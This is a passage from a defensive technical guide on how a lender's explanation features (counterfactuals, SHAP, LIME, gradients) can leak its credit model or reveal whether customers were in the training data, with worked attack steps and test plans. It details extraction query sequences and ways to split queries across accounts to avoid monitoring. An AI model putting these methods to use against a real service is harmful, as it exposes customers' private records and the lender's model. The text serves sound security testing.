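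This should give the lender little comfort. The result requires a smooth boundary, a convex approved region and exact closest counterfactuals, and in experiments the error fell faster than the formula predicts. A copy needs few sides to approximate a nearly flat boundary, and the copies in the table above got most decisions right after 400 queries.

ReLU networks have boundaries made of flat pieces, and one closest counterfactual on each piece is enough to copy the boundary. If there are $k$ pieces and at least a share $v$ of random queries lead to each one, the chance of finding them all in $n$ queries is at least $1-k(1-v)^n$. For 50 pieces and a share of 1%, that chance is at least 67% after 500 queries and 99.8% after 1,000. Small pieces that few queries lead to are the last to be found.

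### Exact copies of trees and forests

Each piece of a decision tree's boundary lies at a fixed value of one feature. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use this property to copy trees and forests exactly. They request the closest counterfactual inside a box in the input space, use it to cut the box in two, and repeat this in each part until no counterfactuals remain.

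Suppose the lender approves anyone with an income above 40 and debts of at most 20. The attacker starts with incomes from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50.

| Query, at the center of the box | Decision | Closest counterfactual in the box | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 25 | Refused | Income 50, debt 20 | Cut at a debt of 20 |
| Income 50, debt 35 | Refused | None | All debts above 20 mean refusal |
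| Income 50, debt 10 | Approved | Income 40, debt 10 | Cut at an income of 40 |
| Income 20, debt 10 | Refused | None | Incomes up to 40 mean refusal |
| Income 70, debt 10 | Approved | None | All the rest are approved |

Five queries recover the model and also prove that the copy is complete, which no trained copy can do.

On COMPAS, the attack recovered random forests of 5 to 100 trees with an average of 74 to 148 queries. The largest forest had over 9,000 nodes, but many trees in a forest are redundant, so a much smaller tree can reproduce all its decisions. The attacks of Aïvodji and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used 3,000 queries and matched the forests on 98% to 100% of test records.

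These counts don't apply to the lender, because Khouna and colleagues used a version of COMPAS with only five features, three of them yes-or-no. For a model with 14 features and one threshold per feature, their formulas give between 29 and 32,767 queries, depending on how the thresholds combine.

### Whether real generators fit the attacks

| Attack | What the generator has to do | Would a lender's generator do it? |
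|---|---|---|
| Linear model, one counterfactual | Return the closest point by straight-line distance, with all features free to change | Rarely |
| Linear model, 15 counterfactuals | Return the closest point by a distance such as the sum of absolute changes, with all features free to change | Partly |
| Copy trained on replies | Return any point with a different decision | Yes |
| DualCF | Explain approvals as well as refusals | Only if the lender chooses to |
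| New loss | Return points fairly near the boundary | Usually |
| Trees and forests | Return the closest point inside a box that the attacker chooses | Only if the form accepts limits |

Real generators often round their answers, use approximate searches and hold some features fixed. Otto and colleagues say their proofs don't cover the last two, or categorical features. But an attacker can often get around a fixed feature, because solving for a linear boundary only takes enough different points on it, and they don't have to be the closest ones to the applications submitted. Suppose the lender never suggests changing years in the current job. The attacker submits the same application with two years and then with twelve, and the suggested debt rises from €9,000 to €10,000, so each year in the job offsets €100 of debt. Rounding the suggestions would hinder this attack more than fixing features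 does.

Approximate counterfactuals can even help an attacker who trains a copy. Khouna and colleagues found that the two older attacks generally worked better with DiCE's approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied. Dissanayake and Dutta compared six generators on HELOC at 200 queries. With their loss function, fidelity was 95% or 96% for five of them, including DiCE with four features fixed, another method that builds in a safety margin, and a third that returns the nearest approved record in the data (which may expose a real customer). For the sixth, C-CHVAE, which uses a neural network to propose realistic records, fidelity was 82%.

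The attack on trees is easier to prevent, since an ordinary refusal letter doesn't let the applicant choose a search region. A web form that lets people set limits, such as "keep my income below €40,000 and my debts above €10,000", comes close to letting them choose one.

### Running the test

If its model is linear, logistic or a scorecard, the lender should start by solving for the boundary, as with gradients and SHAP values. If the model is a tree or forest and the form accepts limits on features, the lender should run Khouna and colleagues' attack.

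For any model, the lender should also train copies in the following ways, under the same controls as in the earlier test:

1. on decisions alone
2. on decisions and boundary points that the attacker finds by bisecting
3. on decisions and counterfactuals, with the ordinary loss
4. on decisions and counterfactuals, with the new loss
5. on DualCF's pairs, if the form explains approvals.

The second copy shows whether withholding counterfactuals would help. Ten bisections shrink the gap between an approved and a refused application to about a thousandth of its original size, so 1,000 decisions yield roughly 100 boundary points. If the second copy needs 1,000 requests to match the fourth copy's results with 100, counterfactuals reduce the number of requests the attack needs by a factor of ten.

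The boundary shift may cause the third copy to do poorly, so a poor result isn't evidence of safety. The lender can check for this by comparing the fidelity figures for approved and refused applicants, since a shifted copy approves many people whom the lender refuses but rarely makes the opposite mistake. The lender should also try more than one type of copy. When the target was a tree or forest, Khouna and colleagues got higher fidelity from copies of the same type than from neural networks.

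### What a low query count means for detection

The 10,000-query budget in the lender's threat description is far more than some of these attacks need. On the Adult dataset, the copies that Aïvodji and colleagues trained had already reached about 92% fidelity after 250 queries. The lender should therefore add points at 1, 15 and 50 queries to its fidelity curves.

Monitoring works best against attacks that send many queries or unusual ones. The attack on trees submits the exact center of one box after another, and DualCF repeatedly requests explanations for approved applications, so both leave a pattern. The basic attack of Aïvodji and colleagues leaves no such pattern. None of its queries depends on an earlier reply, so the attacker can send realistic records in any order and divide them among several accounts. With a limit of 50 applications per person, five people could send all 250.

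An attacker may be able to copy a linear model without submitting any invented applications. Fifteen refused applicants with sufficiently different finances could pool the counterfactuals in their letters and solve for the model's decision boundary, though only approximately if the lender rounds its figures. Each would have made one genuine application, and in the EU the lender may be required to give each of them that explanation.

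## Testing whether the explanation's own values reveal training records

An attacker who has a customer's record can submit it through the lender's form and study the returned explanation. If explanations of training records tend to differ from those of other records, the attacker can use the explanation's values alone to infer whether the record was in the training data.

### Small values as a sign of membership

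The first attack of this kind, which Shokri and colleagues published in 2019, reduces the whole explanation to one number. For an explanation $\phi(x)$ with $n$ values and mean $\mu$, the attacker computes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi(x))=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\phi_i(x)-\mu\bigr)^2$$

and labels the record a member if the result is at or below a threshold $\tau$.

Training pushes the decision boundary away from members, and in many networks the output levels off with distance from the boundary. Members therefore tend to have small slopes, which have a small variance.

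In a logistic regression, the link between the explanation's variance and the model's confidence is exact. The gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$ for a score of $p$, so the variance is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^2$. An applicant who scores 0.55 gets an explanation with about 27 times the variance of one who scores 0.95. For this model, the variance reveals only how confident the model is, but a lender that hides its scores and returns gradients still discloses that confidence.

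Shokri and colleagues used shadow models to set the threshold. A threshold set with three shadow models did nearly as well as the best possible one, which an attacker could find only by already knowing which records were members. Half the records in each test were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training / new records | Attack on gradients |
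|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% / 75% | Worked |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% / 52% | Worked |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 93% / 53% | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 97% / 29% | Ineffective |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% / 61% | Ineffective |
| Adult | 14, coded as 104 | 85% / 85% | Ineffective |

Integrated Gradients gave results similar to those for plain gradients. On the images, the variance differed so much between pictures that it hid any effect of membership, even though the models were badly overfitted. On Adult and Hospital, where the models hardly overfitted, attacks using the model's loss also failed.

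Shokri and colleagues also combined the explanation with the model's prediction and its loss. The combination did no better than the strongest of the three alone, and they found no sign that explanations helped an attacker who had the loss. Someone who sees a customer's score and knows how the loan turned out can calculate the model's loss, so the explanation would leak almost nothing more to them. The explanation matters more when the form hides the score, as the lender's does.

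The lender's small number of features, 14, is also in its favor. On artificial data with 10,000 training records, the size of the gradient had almost no correlation with membership at 100 features or fewer, but a correlation appeared at around 1,000. With few features, the records fill the space so densely that members and non-members are equally likely to be near the boundary. However, the range of feature counts in which the correlation appeared shifted with the size of the network, and because a correlation is an average, it could be low even if a handful of customers were exposed.

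### Why LIME and SmoothGrad looked safe

The same attack did no better than guessing when it used LIME or SmoothGrad explanations. Each LIME explanation took several seconds to compute, so Shokri and colleagues tested LIME only on Purchase and Texas, with models trained on only 1,000 records. In this smaller experiment the gradient attack also failed on Purchase, so only Texas provides a useful comparison.

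They suggest that both methods are resistant because the methods query the model on altered inputs that don't resemble real data. Training has not determined the model's behavior on such inputs, so its answers there may reveal nothing it memorized about the original record.

This protection has drawbacks. If a model gets a record right because it memorized the label, an accurate explanation should reflect that, and Shokri and colleagues argue that failing to do so is a major flaw. Artificial inputs can also be easy to recognize. Dylan Slack and colleagues, whom Shokri's team cites, showed that a dishonest operator can detect LIME's queries and answer them differently, making a biased model appear fair.

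The protection was also specific to this attack. Later attacks, including XposedMIA, which the next section covers, obtained a signal from LIME. The 2019 result is therefore not a good reason for a lender to choose LIME or SmoothGrad.

### Explanations that name training records

Some explanations consist of training records. A method by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang estimates how much the model's loss on the applicant's record would change if the lender removed a given training record and retrained. The applicant then receives the records of the past customers whose removal would change the loss most.

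This discloses other people's records directly. It also makes membership inference trivial, because a training record often has a large influence on its own prediction. The attacker submits a record, and if it comes back, it was certainly in the training data. Shokri and colleagues measured how often this happens for logistic regressions trained on about 2,000 records.

| Dataset | Members exposed, one record returned | Five returned | Ten returned |
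|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Hospital | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |

Unusual records were often at greater risk. With one record returned, the method exposed 64% of the photographs of birds, which made up 0.6% of the image set. In the hospital data, it exposed 61% of children under ten. But in the Adult data, Black people were slightly less exposed than average, and people under 20 were hardly exposed at all.

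An attacker can also recover training records without having any to start with. Shokri and colleagues designed an attack that searches parts of the input space where the records already found have no influence, so that it finds new ones. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 images, but only 4% to 5% of the records in the Adult and Hospital datasets, because the number it is guaranteed to find depends on the number of features, and these datasets have few.

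### A re-test at a low false-positive rate

The attack on feature weights looked even weaker in *Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which measured how many members it found while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members as members. The attack model received the full explanation and the target model's loss. On CIFAR-100, it found between 0.3% and 0.6% of members across seven explanation methods. An older attack that used only the target model's outputs found 0.5%, and guessing would find 0.1%.

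But when Liu and colleagues explained the same images with a model that had trained on them and one that hadn't, the two sets of maps clearly differed. On a similarity scale where identical maps score 1, the averages ranged from 0.12 for Integrated Gradients to 0.73 for Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a layer inside the network.

They concluded that members' predictions depend more heavily on a few key features, and designed an attack to exploit this:

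1. Request an explanation of the image.
2. Remove a growing share of its pixels, starting with the most important, and record how far the model's confidence falls at each step. Fill each gap with a blend of the neighboring pixels so that the image still looks natural.
3. Repeat this starting with the least important pixels.
4. Use a shadow model to learn which of these confidence drops best separate members from non-members.
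5. Train a classifier on those drops, the loss and the image's class, and apply it to the target model.

This result is consistent with the earlier attack's assumption that predictions for members are harder to change, because that attack concerns tiny changes to a record, while this one removes whole parts of it. The model's confidence fell more for members even when Liu and colleagues compared only images with a loss below 0.01, where an attack based on loss can't tell members from non-members.

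### How much of the gain comes from the extra queries

The new attack sends the model many altered copies of each image, and the responses would reveal something about membership even if the attacker chose which pixels to alter without an explanation. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing patches of similar color and texture, chosen without regard to the explanation. The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. CINIC-10 is a larger relative of CIFAR-10, and GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs.

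| Dataset | Best of four older attacks, outputs only | New attack without explanations | New attack with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 4.3–5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0–1.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8–2.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6–1.4% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the gain comes from the altered queries, and the explanations add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points. On CINIC-10, all of the gain comes from the explanations. Explanations therefore leak membership, but comparing the first and last columns would overstate how much they leak on CIFAR-100.

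The version without explanations is an imperfect control because it removes patches instead of single pixels. Liu and colleagues also ran a test that kept the pixels and randomized only their order. With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, this reduced the share of members found from 5.0% to 3.4%, so knowing the order added 1.6 percentage points.

In a further comparison, the attacker took explanations from a shadow model instead of the target, and the attack found 2.2% to 3.7% of CIFAR-100 members. It found more with no explanations at all, so the inaccurate explanations seem to have made it worse. The comparison therefore does not by itself show that the target's own explanations are valuable to an attacker.

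Attackers with more resources can do better without explanations. LiRA, an attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, trains many shadow models to learn how the target should behave on each record. With 256 shadow models, it found 7.2% of CIFAR-10 members from outputs alone, and adding the new attack's features raised this to 8.3%. With only 16 shadow models, the same addition raised it from 1.1% to 2.6%. The added features therefore helped more when the attacker had fewer shadow models, although neither comparison separates the effect of the explanations from that of the extra queries.

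Running this attack on the lender would require the model's confidence in every altered application. The form returns only a decision, but full SHAP values would supply the score. The attack would also have to stay within the assumed limit of ten queries per customer. Submitting the original application, then removing the most important of its 14 features, then the top two, and so on up to the top nine, would use all ten.

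### Judging each record by its own standard

A single threshold for everyone wastes information, since some people's explanations are large whether or not they are members. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, adapted LiRA to explanations to deal with this. For each record, the attacker trains some shadow models with it and some without it, and records a summary $s$ of the explanation from each. The summary can be the variance or a norm, such as the sum of the absolute values. The attacker then fits a normal distribution to each group and computes

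$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(s_{\text{target}};\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s_{\text{target}};\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

A large ratio means that the target's explanation looks like those from models that trained on the record.

Suppose two customers of the lender both get an explanation with a sum of 2.2, so a single threshold would treat them alike. The standard deviation is 0.5 in every group. For the first customer, the average sum is 2.0 when her record is in the training data and 4.0 when it isn't, so the ratio is about 600 and she is almost certainly a member. For the second, the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, so the ratio is 1 and the attacker learns nothing.

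Huang and colleagues tested this on vision transformers, large image models that someone else has trained on general pictures and the owner then fine-tunes on a smaller dataset. The attack tries to identify the fine-tuning images. With one threshold for all images, the older variance attack found between 0.12% and 0.21% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, barely better than guessing. The likelihood ratio with the sum of absolute values found many more.

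| Dataset | Absolute gradients | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 101 (photographs of dishes) | 21.0% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.3% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.1% | Not reported | 0.3% |
| SVHN | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| GTSRB | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The Food 101 figure has a reported spread of 14 points either way. Gradient SHAP, which leaked least, approximates SHAP by averaging gradients over noisy inputs. A lender wouldn't use it for a model made of decision trees, so its low figures are weak evidence of how much SHAP leaks in general.

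Most of the improvement over the variance attack comes from judging records individually, which an attacker can also do without explanations. The fairer baseline is therefore LiRA applied to the model's loss. Huang and colleagues made this comparison only once, on CIFAR-10, where the loss-based attack found 5.4% of members and the explanation-based attack found 9.3%. This is the strongest evidence that an explanation can reveal more about membership than the loss does. Huang and colleagues didn't test the two together, so it is unknown how much more an attacker with both could learn.

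They present it as an advantage that the attacker doesn't need to know the record's true label. The attacker can query the target without it, but needs a label to train a shadow model on the record, as Shokri and colleagues had pointed out when they decided against individual thresholds. For the lender, the label is whether the customer repaid the loan. An attacker who doesn't know this would have to guess, perhaps from the lender's own decision.

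### Leakage from 15 methods

In the broadest comparison so far, *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) attacked 15 explanation methods at their default settings on three image datasets, using only the explanations. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members found ranged from under 1% to 81%. The highest figure was on the traffic-sign dataset for Anchors, which explains a prediction by giving a set of conditions sufficient to keep it the same.

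These figures depend on an unusual way of training the attack. Ben Hmida and colleagues first followed the standard method, in which the shadow model's members and non-members come from the same population, and found almost no leakage. They then took the shadow model's members from the target's own training data and its non-members from a different source, ran the attack with 20 random seeds and kept the best result. The CIFAR-10 results show the difference between the two approaches.

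| Method | Standard recipe | New recipe | New recipe, with no overlap between the shadow model's and target's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.4% | 10.3% | 4.6% |
| SHAP | 0.4% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.1% | 10.4% | 5.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Removing the overlap affected the results for some methods, but it doesn't explain most of the increase. The choice of non-members is a more likely cause. A classifier given members from one source and non-members from another can learn to tell the sources apart, which is much easier than recognizing membership. Keeping the best of 20 runs raises the figures further. The standard recipe is closer to the lender's situation, where members and non-members are both ordinary applicants. However, it used only one shadow model, and a better-equipped attacker might find more.

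Ben Hmida and colleagues attribute leakage to three properties of an explanation: sparsity (a few features get nearly all the weight), extreme gradient values, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. Their evidence comes mainly from changing each method's settings. For example, SHAP for images scores patches of pixels, and using fewer patches leaked less but made the explanation less useful. They did not measure how well the three properties predict leakage across methods. They also call gradient-based methods the most susceptible, although Anchors, which doesn't use gradients, leaked most on two of their three datasets.

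The rankings differ between these studies. SmoothGrad gave no signal in the 2019 experiments, but Liu and colleagues found that it gave the strongest signal on CIFAR-100. LIME's signal was among the weakest in their tests but among the strongest of the popular methods in *DeepLeak*. A lender therefore can't pick a safe method from a published list and has to measure the leakage from its own model and settings.

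### Publishing a simple model of the whole

If the lender publishes a small decision tree summarizing its decisions, people can attack the tree as well as the original model. Trepan, one method for making such trees, starts with the original training records, adds artificial ones, and labels them all by querying the original model. The tree therefore depends directly on the training records. It may also report a probability for each prediction even when the original model's interface returns only a decision.

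Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025), in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*, compare the two by running a membership attack on each:

$$\Delta_\mu=\mu(\text{attack on the explainer})-\mu(\text{attack on the original model}),$$

where $\mu$ is the attack's accuracy, precision or recall. A positive value means that the explainer is the leakier of the two. One of their attacks uses only decisions. It makes many altered copies of a record and counts how many keep the same decision, on the theory that members' decisions are more stable. Naretto and colleagues conclude that an explainer can add to the exposure even when the attacker knows very little about the training data.

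The lender should adapt this comparison. Anyone who downloads the tree can still use the web form, so the lender should compare an attack that uses both with one that uses only the form. It should also measure the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate instead of recall.

### Running the test

If an explanation returns real training records, the lender doesn't need a statistical test. It should submit its training records, count how many the explanations return, and treat each returned record as a disclosure.

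To test feature weights, the lender can train 64 models with its usual settings, each on a random half of its records, so that each record is in the training data of about 32 models. The lender attacks one model, using the other 63 as shadow models, and repeats this with several other targets. An outsider wouldn't have the lender's records, so this test is harsher than most real attacks. The summary should include the variance and the sum of absolute values, computed from explanations rounded as applicants would see them. LIME's output varies at random, so the attacker should be allowed to average ten explanations of the same record. If applicants receive only the names of four features, the lender can compare how often the same list appears with and without the record in the training data.

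Each result needs a comparison that isolates one source of information.

| The attacker has | Compare with | What a gap means |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and explanation | Decision only | The explanation reveals membership |
| Decision, score and explanation | Decision and score | It reveals more than the score would |
| Confidence after removing the features ranked highest | Confidence after removing the same number at random | The ranking itself helps |

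The first comparison matters most for the lender's current form. The third applies if the form returns scores or full SHAP values, and both sides must use the same number of queries.

Members and non-members have to come from the same population and period. If the members applied in 2023 and the non-members in 2026, an attack could succeed just by exploiting a rise in incomes between those years. Splitting the data randomly in half avoids this problem. As in the extraction tests, the lender should average over all its runs and report the spread.

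At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a true-positive rate of 0.3% is evidence of a leak only if the test is large enough to rule out chance. The lender should also check whether the attack identifies the same few customers whichever model it targets, because those customers face a serious risk even when the overall rate is low. If it does, the lender should check whether they belong to small groups, such as very young applicants or people with unusual incomes.

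## Testing whether distance to the decision boundary reveals training records

An explanation can also reveal how far a record lies from the decision boundary. Training tends to push the boundary away from the records the model was trained on, so an attacker may be able to tell whether a customer's record was in the training data by how much it has to change before the decision changes.

### Measuring distance with decisions alone

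An attacker who sees only decisions has to find the boundary by trial and error. A common method, HopSkipJump, takes an altered record that gets a different decision and moves it closer to the original in small steps, keeping it just across the boundary. The size of the remaining change is the estimated distance.

Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues based a membership attack on this method in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020). They compared it with the crude rule of labeling a record a member whenever the model is right about it. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the crude rule has an accuracy of

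$$\frac12+\frac{\text{training accuracy}-\text{test accuracy}}{2},$$

which is 56.5% for the accuracies of 98% and 85% in the earlier example.

The distance attack needs many queries to do much better than the crude rule. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack needs about 2,500 queries per record to match the best attack that uses the model's confidence. With fewer than 100 queries, it gains only about four percentage points over the crude rule.

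More queries don't stop the distances of members and non-members from overlapping. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) points out that some non-members lie far from the boundary and some members lie close to it. According to *OSLO* (2024), attacks that use only the model's decisions also struggle to find many members at low false-positive rates.

A counterfactual gives an estimate of the distance in one query. In the two-feature example, the counterfactual raised the applicant's income by 6 and cut the debts by 12, so the estimated distance is $\sqrt{6^2+12^2}\approx13.4$. The lender's threat description allows ten queries per customer, which is too few for HopSkipJump but more than enough to get a counterfactual.

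### Attacks on counterfactual distance

*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) presents two membership inference attacks that need one counterfactual per record. The simpler attack labels a record as a member of the training set if the distance between the record and its counterfactual exceeds a threshold.

The other attack, like Huang and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, compares each record's distance with what is typical for that record, but it uses only shadow models that did not train on the record. The attacker requests a counterfactual for the record from each shadow model and fits a normal distribution to the logarithms of the distances. Suppose a customer's typical distance under the shadow models is 8, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale. If her distance under the lender's model is 13.4, it is 2.6 standard deviations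 above the typical value for a non-member, and only about 0.5% of non-members would be that far out.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the attacks on neural networks, each trained on 5,000 records. The table shows the share of members that the shadow-model attack found at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1%. The last three columns give results for three counterfactual generators: a gradient search like Wachter and colleagues' method; Growing Spheres, which samples points at increasing distances until the decision changes; and C-CHVAE, the neural-network method from the extraction tests.

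| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training / new records | Gradient search | Growing Spheres | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 13 | 98% / 81% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| HELOC | 23 | 100% / 67% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 42 | 91% / 53% | 1.1% | 1.6% | Found no counterfactuals |

Six of the eight results are close to random guessing. Both clear successes are on HELOC, where the model had memorized its training data. But the Diabetes model was also badly overfitted and leaked almost nothing, so overfitting alone doesn't make this attack work.

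The highest figure, 5.13%, probably doesn't reflect distance to the boundary. To get it, Pawelczyk and colleagues had to reverse the rule and label records with unusually small distances as members. Their explanation is that networks like the one in C-CHVAE tend to generate records close to those they trained on. A member's counterfactual is then close to her record because the generator learned from that record, regardless of where the boundary is.

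The crude rule also compares well with the distance attacks on HELOC, where its accuracy would be about 66%, against 64% for the best of them. However, using the rule requires knowing whether each person really repaid, and it would wrongly flag 67% of non-members. The distance attack can be set to wrongly flag only 1% of them.

In further tests on artificial data, the attack on logistic regressions improved as the number of features rose from 100 to 7,000. Making a neural network larger helped the attack a great deal at 150 features but not at 50. These results suggest that the attack may be less effective against a lender's model with only 14 features.

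An independent test found even less leakage. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the shadow-model attack on four datasets with four generators. Success was measured by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was between 0.47 and 0.51 in 14 of the 16 combinations. The highest was 0.652 on COMPAS, where the attack found 2.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. This version of COMPAS has only eight features, but it was also the smallest dataset.

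Babaei and colleagues say their rule labels records with large distances as non-members, the opposite of what Pawelczyk and colleagues did with most generators. If Babaei and colleagues' code also does this, part of the weak performance could come from applying the rule in the wrong direction. But reversing it would only raise an AUC of 0.47 to 0.53, so most of the results would still be close to guessing.

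### What a flag means for one person

Even the 5.13% result is weak evidence about one person if few of the people the attacker checks are members, as in the earlier example with 100 members among 10,000 people. If a share $\pi$ are members, the precision, meaning the share of flagged people who really are members, is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. For 10,000 people, a TPR of 5.13% and an FPR of 1%, it works out as follows.

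| Members among those checked | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 257 | 50 | 84% |
| 10% | 51 | 90 | 36% |
| 1% | 5 | 99 | 5% |

A flag multiplies the odds of membership by 5.13 in every row, but those odds start at 1 to 1 in the first row and 1 to 99 in the last. For half of the flagged records in the last row to be members, the attacker would need the same TPR at an FPR of about 0.05%.

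Most published tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. In the lender example, this would correspond to an attacker who knows that a person is a customer and that the lender trained its model on half its customers. An attacker checking everyone in a town would be closer to the last row.

### Reading the distance from LIME

A LIME explanation contains no second record, but its local model has a boundary of its own: the points where its score is 0.5. Hamdache and colleagues use the distance to that boundary as a stand-in for the distance to the real one. If the local model has coefficients $w$ and gives the record a score of $g(x)$, the distance is

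$$d=\frac{|g(x)-0.5|}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad \lVert w\rVert=\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+\cdots}.$$

The score $g(x)$ is the intercept plus each feature's contribution. Applicant A below is the one from the earlier LIME example, with coefficients of $-0.37$ for income and $-0.27$ for debt. Applicant B has the same coefficients but a higher intercept.

| Applicant | Intercept | Score, local model | Variance of the coefficients | Distance |
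|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.005 | $0.35/0.458\approx0.76$ |
| B | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.005 | $0.15/0.458\approx0.33$ |

This helps explain why Shokri and colleagues found no leakage from LIME in 2019. They looked at the variance of the coefficients, which is the same for both applicants, even though one is more than twice as far from the decision boundary as the other. The target models also differed between the studies, so the change of statistic may not fully account for the different results. Calculating both statistics from the same explanations would show whether it does.

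The attack needs the local model's intercept, which a service could easily leave out. Anyone who has the intercept can also add up the local model's terms to get an approximate score, even if the service hides the real one. It is therefore unclear how much the distance adds to knowing the model's confidence. Hamdache and colleagues compare their results with other researchers' published results for score-based attacks, but they do not run those attacks on the same models.

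### Setting the threshold

Hamdache and colleagues don't assume that members lie farther from the boundary. Their attacker has a few records of known membership, requests an explanation for each, and uses the distances to choose a rule:

1. Try every observed distance as a threshold, first labeling larger distances as members and then smaller ones. Keep the direction that gives the highest accuracy.
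2. In that direction, choose the threshold at which the accuracy for members and for non-members is most nearly equal.

Suppose four members have distances of 4, 7, 8 and 9, and four non-members have distances of 2, 3, 5 and 6. Labeling every record above 6 a member classifies seven of the eight correctly, so larger distances indicate membership. But that threshold correctly classifies all four non-members and only three of the members. Step 2 therefore sets the threshold at 5, which correctly classifies three of each group.

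On Purchase-100, the shopping dataset, two calibration records gave a LIME threshold of 10.76 and the wrong direction. The threshold fell to 10.33 with 10 records, 6.72 with 20 and 5.72 with 30. Both the threshold and the direction became stable at about 30 records. After this, the attacker needs one query for each new person.

For their main results, Hamdache and colleagues calibrated the attacks on 270 to 300 members and as many non-members. Using so many records probably made little difference. When they repeated one of the counterfactual attacks with 30 records from each group, its accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 92.1% for the full set.

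### How well the attack works

The targets were neural networks, and half the records in each test came from the training data. The Wachter column shows results for the 2017 counterfactual method. NICE builds a counterfactual by copying values from a similar record that received a different decision. The last column shows results for the crude rule, which Hamdache and colleagues ran on their own targets.

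| Dataset | Features | LIME | NICE | Wachter | Growing Spheres | Correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 600 | 85% | 85% | 92% | 95% | 69% |
| Location (places people visited) | 446 | 71% | 74% | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Texas-100 (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 64% | 63% | 76% | 82% | 65% |
| Adult | 14 | Near chance | 51% | 49% | 49% | Not reported |

These targets were heavily overfitted. The last column and the formula above imply that their accuracy was 30 to 38 percentage points higher on training records than on new ones. On Texas-100, the LIME attack did slightly worse than the crude rule, which doesn't use model explanations. The gains on Purchase-100 are much more convincing, at 16 points for LIME and 26 for Growing Spheres. The attack also has the advantage of not needing each person's true outcome.

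Adult is the dataset most like the lender's, and the attack failed on it with all four methods. Hamdache and colleagues suggest that it failed because Adult has few features and because the model did about equally well on training and new records, but their test can't separate these two explanations. The Adult model that Pawelczyk and colleagues attacked was overfitted by 17 points and still leaked almost nothing, which suggests that having few features gives some protection even when a model overfits.

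Hamdache and colleagues report only accuracy and AUC, not how many members the attack finds at a low false-positive rate. Because their calibration balances the two kinds of error, an accuracy of 95% means that the attack wrongly flags about 5% of non-members. If 1% of the people checked are members, only about 16% of those flagged are members. For LIME on Purchase-100, that share is 5%, no better than in the HELOC example. A stricter threshold might do better, but each test had at most 700 non-members, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would mean less than one mistake.

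An attacker also has to find the calibration records. Hamdache and colleagues suggest they could come from leaked training data, or from data the attacker contributed to a shared model. In the lender's case, a more likely attacker is a loan broker who has sent it dozens of customers over the years and knows who borrowed. The broker would still need records of similar people who were not in the training data, such as clients who went to other lenders.

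### Other ways the generator leaks

A failed search can also reveal membership. On Texas-100, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 96% of non-members but only 78% of members, probably because members lie farther from the boundary and the search stopped before reaching it. Failure was about five times as likely for a member. If a lender's form displayed "no suggestion available", that message would be about as strong a signal of membership as the flag in the HELOC example.

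Hamdache and colleagues also attacked image classifiers using two kinds of counterfactuals. With SEDC, which blurs parts of an image until the classification changes, the attack was right 72% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. With DiVE, which uses a neural network to generate an altered image, it was right 84% and 75% of the time.

With DiVE, as with C-CHVAE, members were closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were to theirs. The DiVE generator for CIFAR-10 had been trained on 8,100 of the target model's training images, so the generator may have memorized them, rather than the target model. If a lender trains a generator on its customers' records, both the generator and the credit model can leak them, and reducing overfitting in the credit model would not protect the generator.

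### Adding counterfactuals to a shadow-model attack

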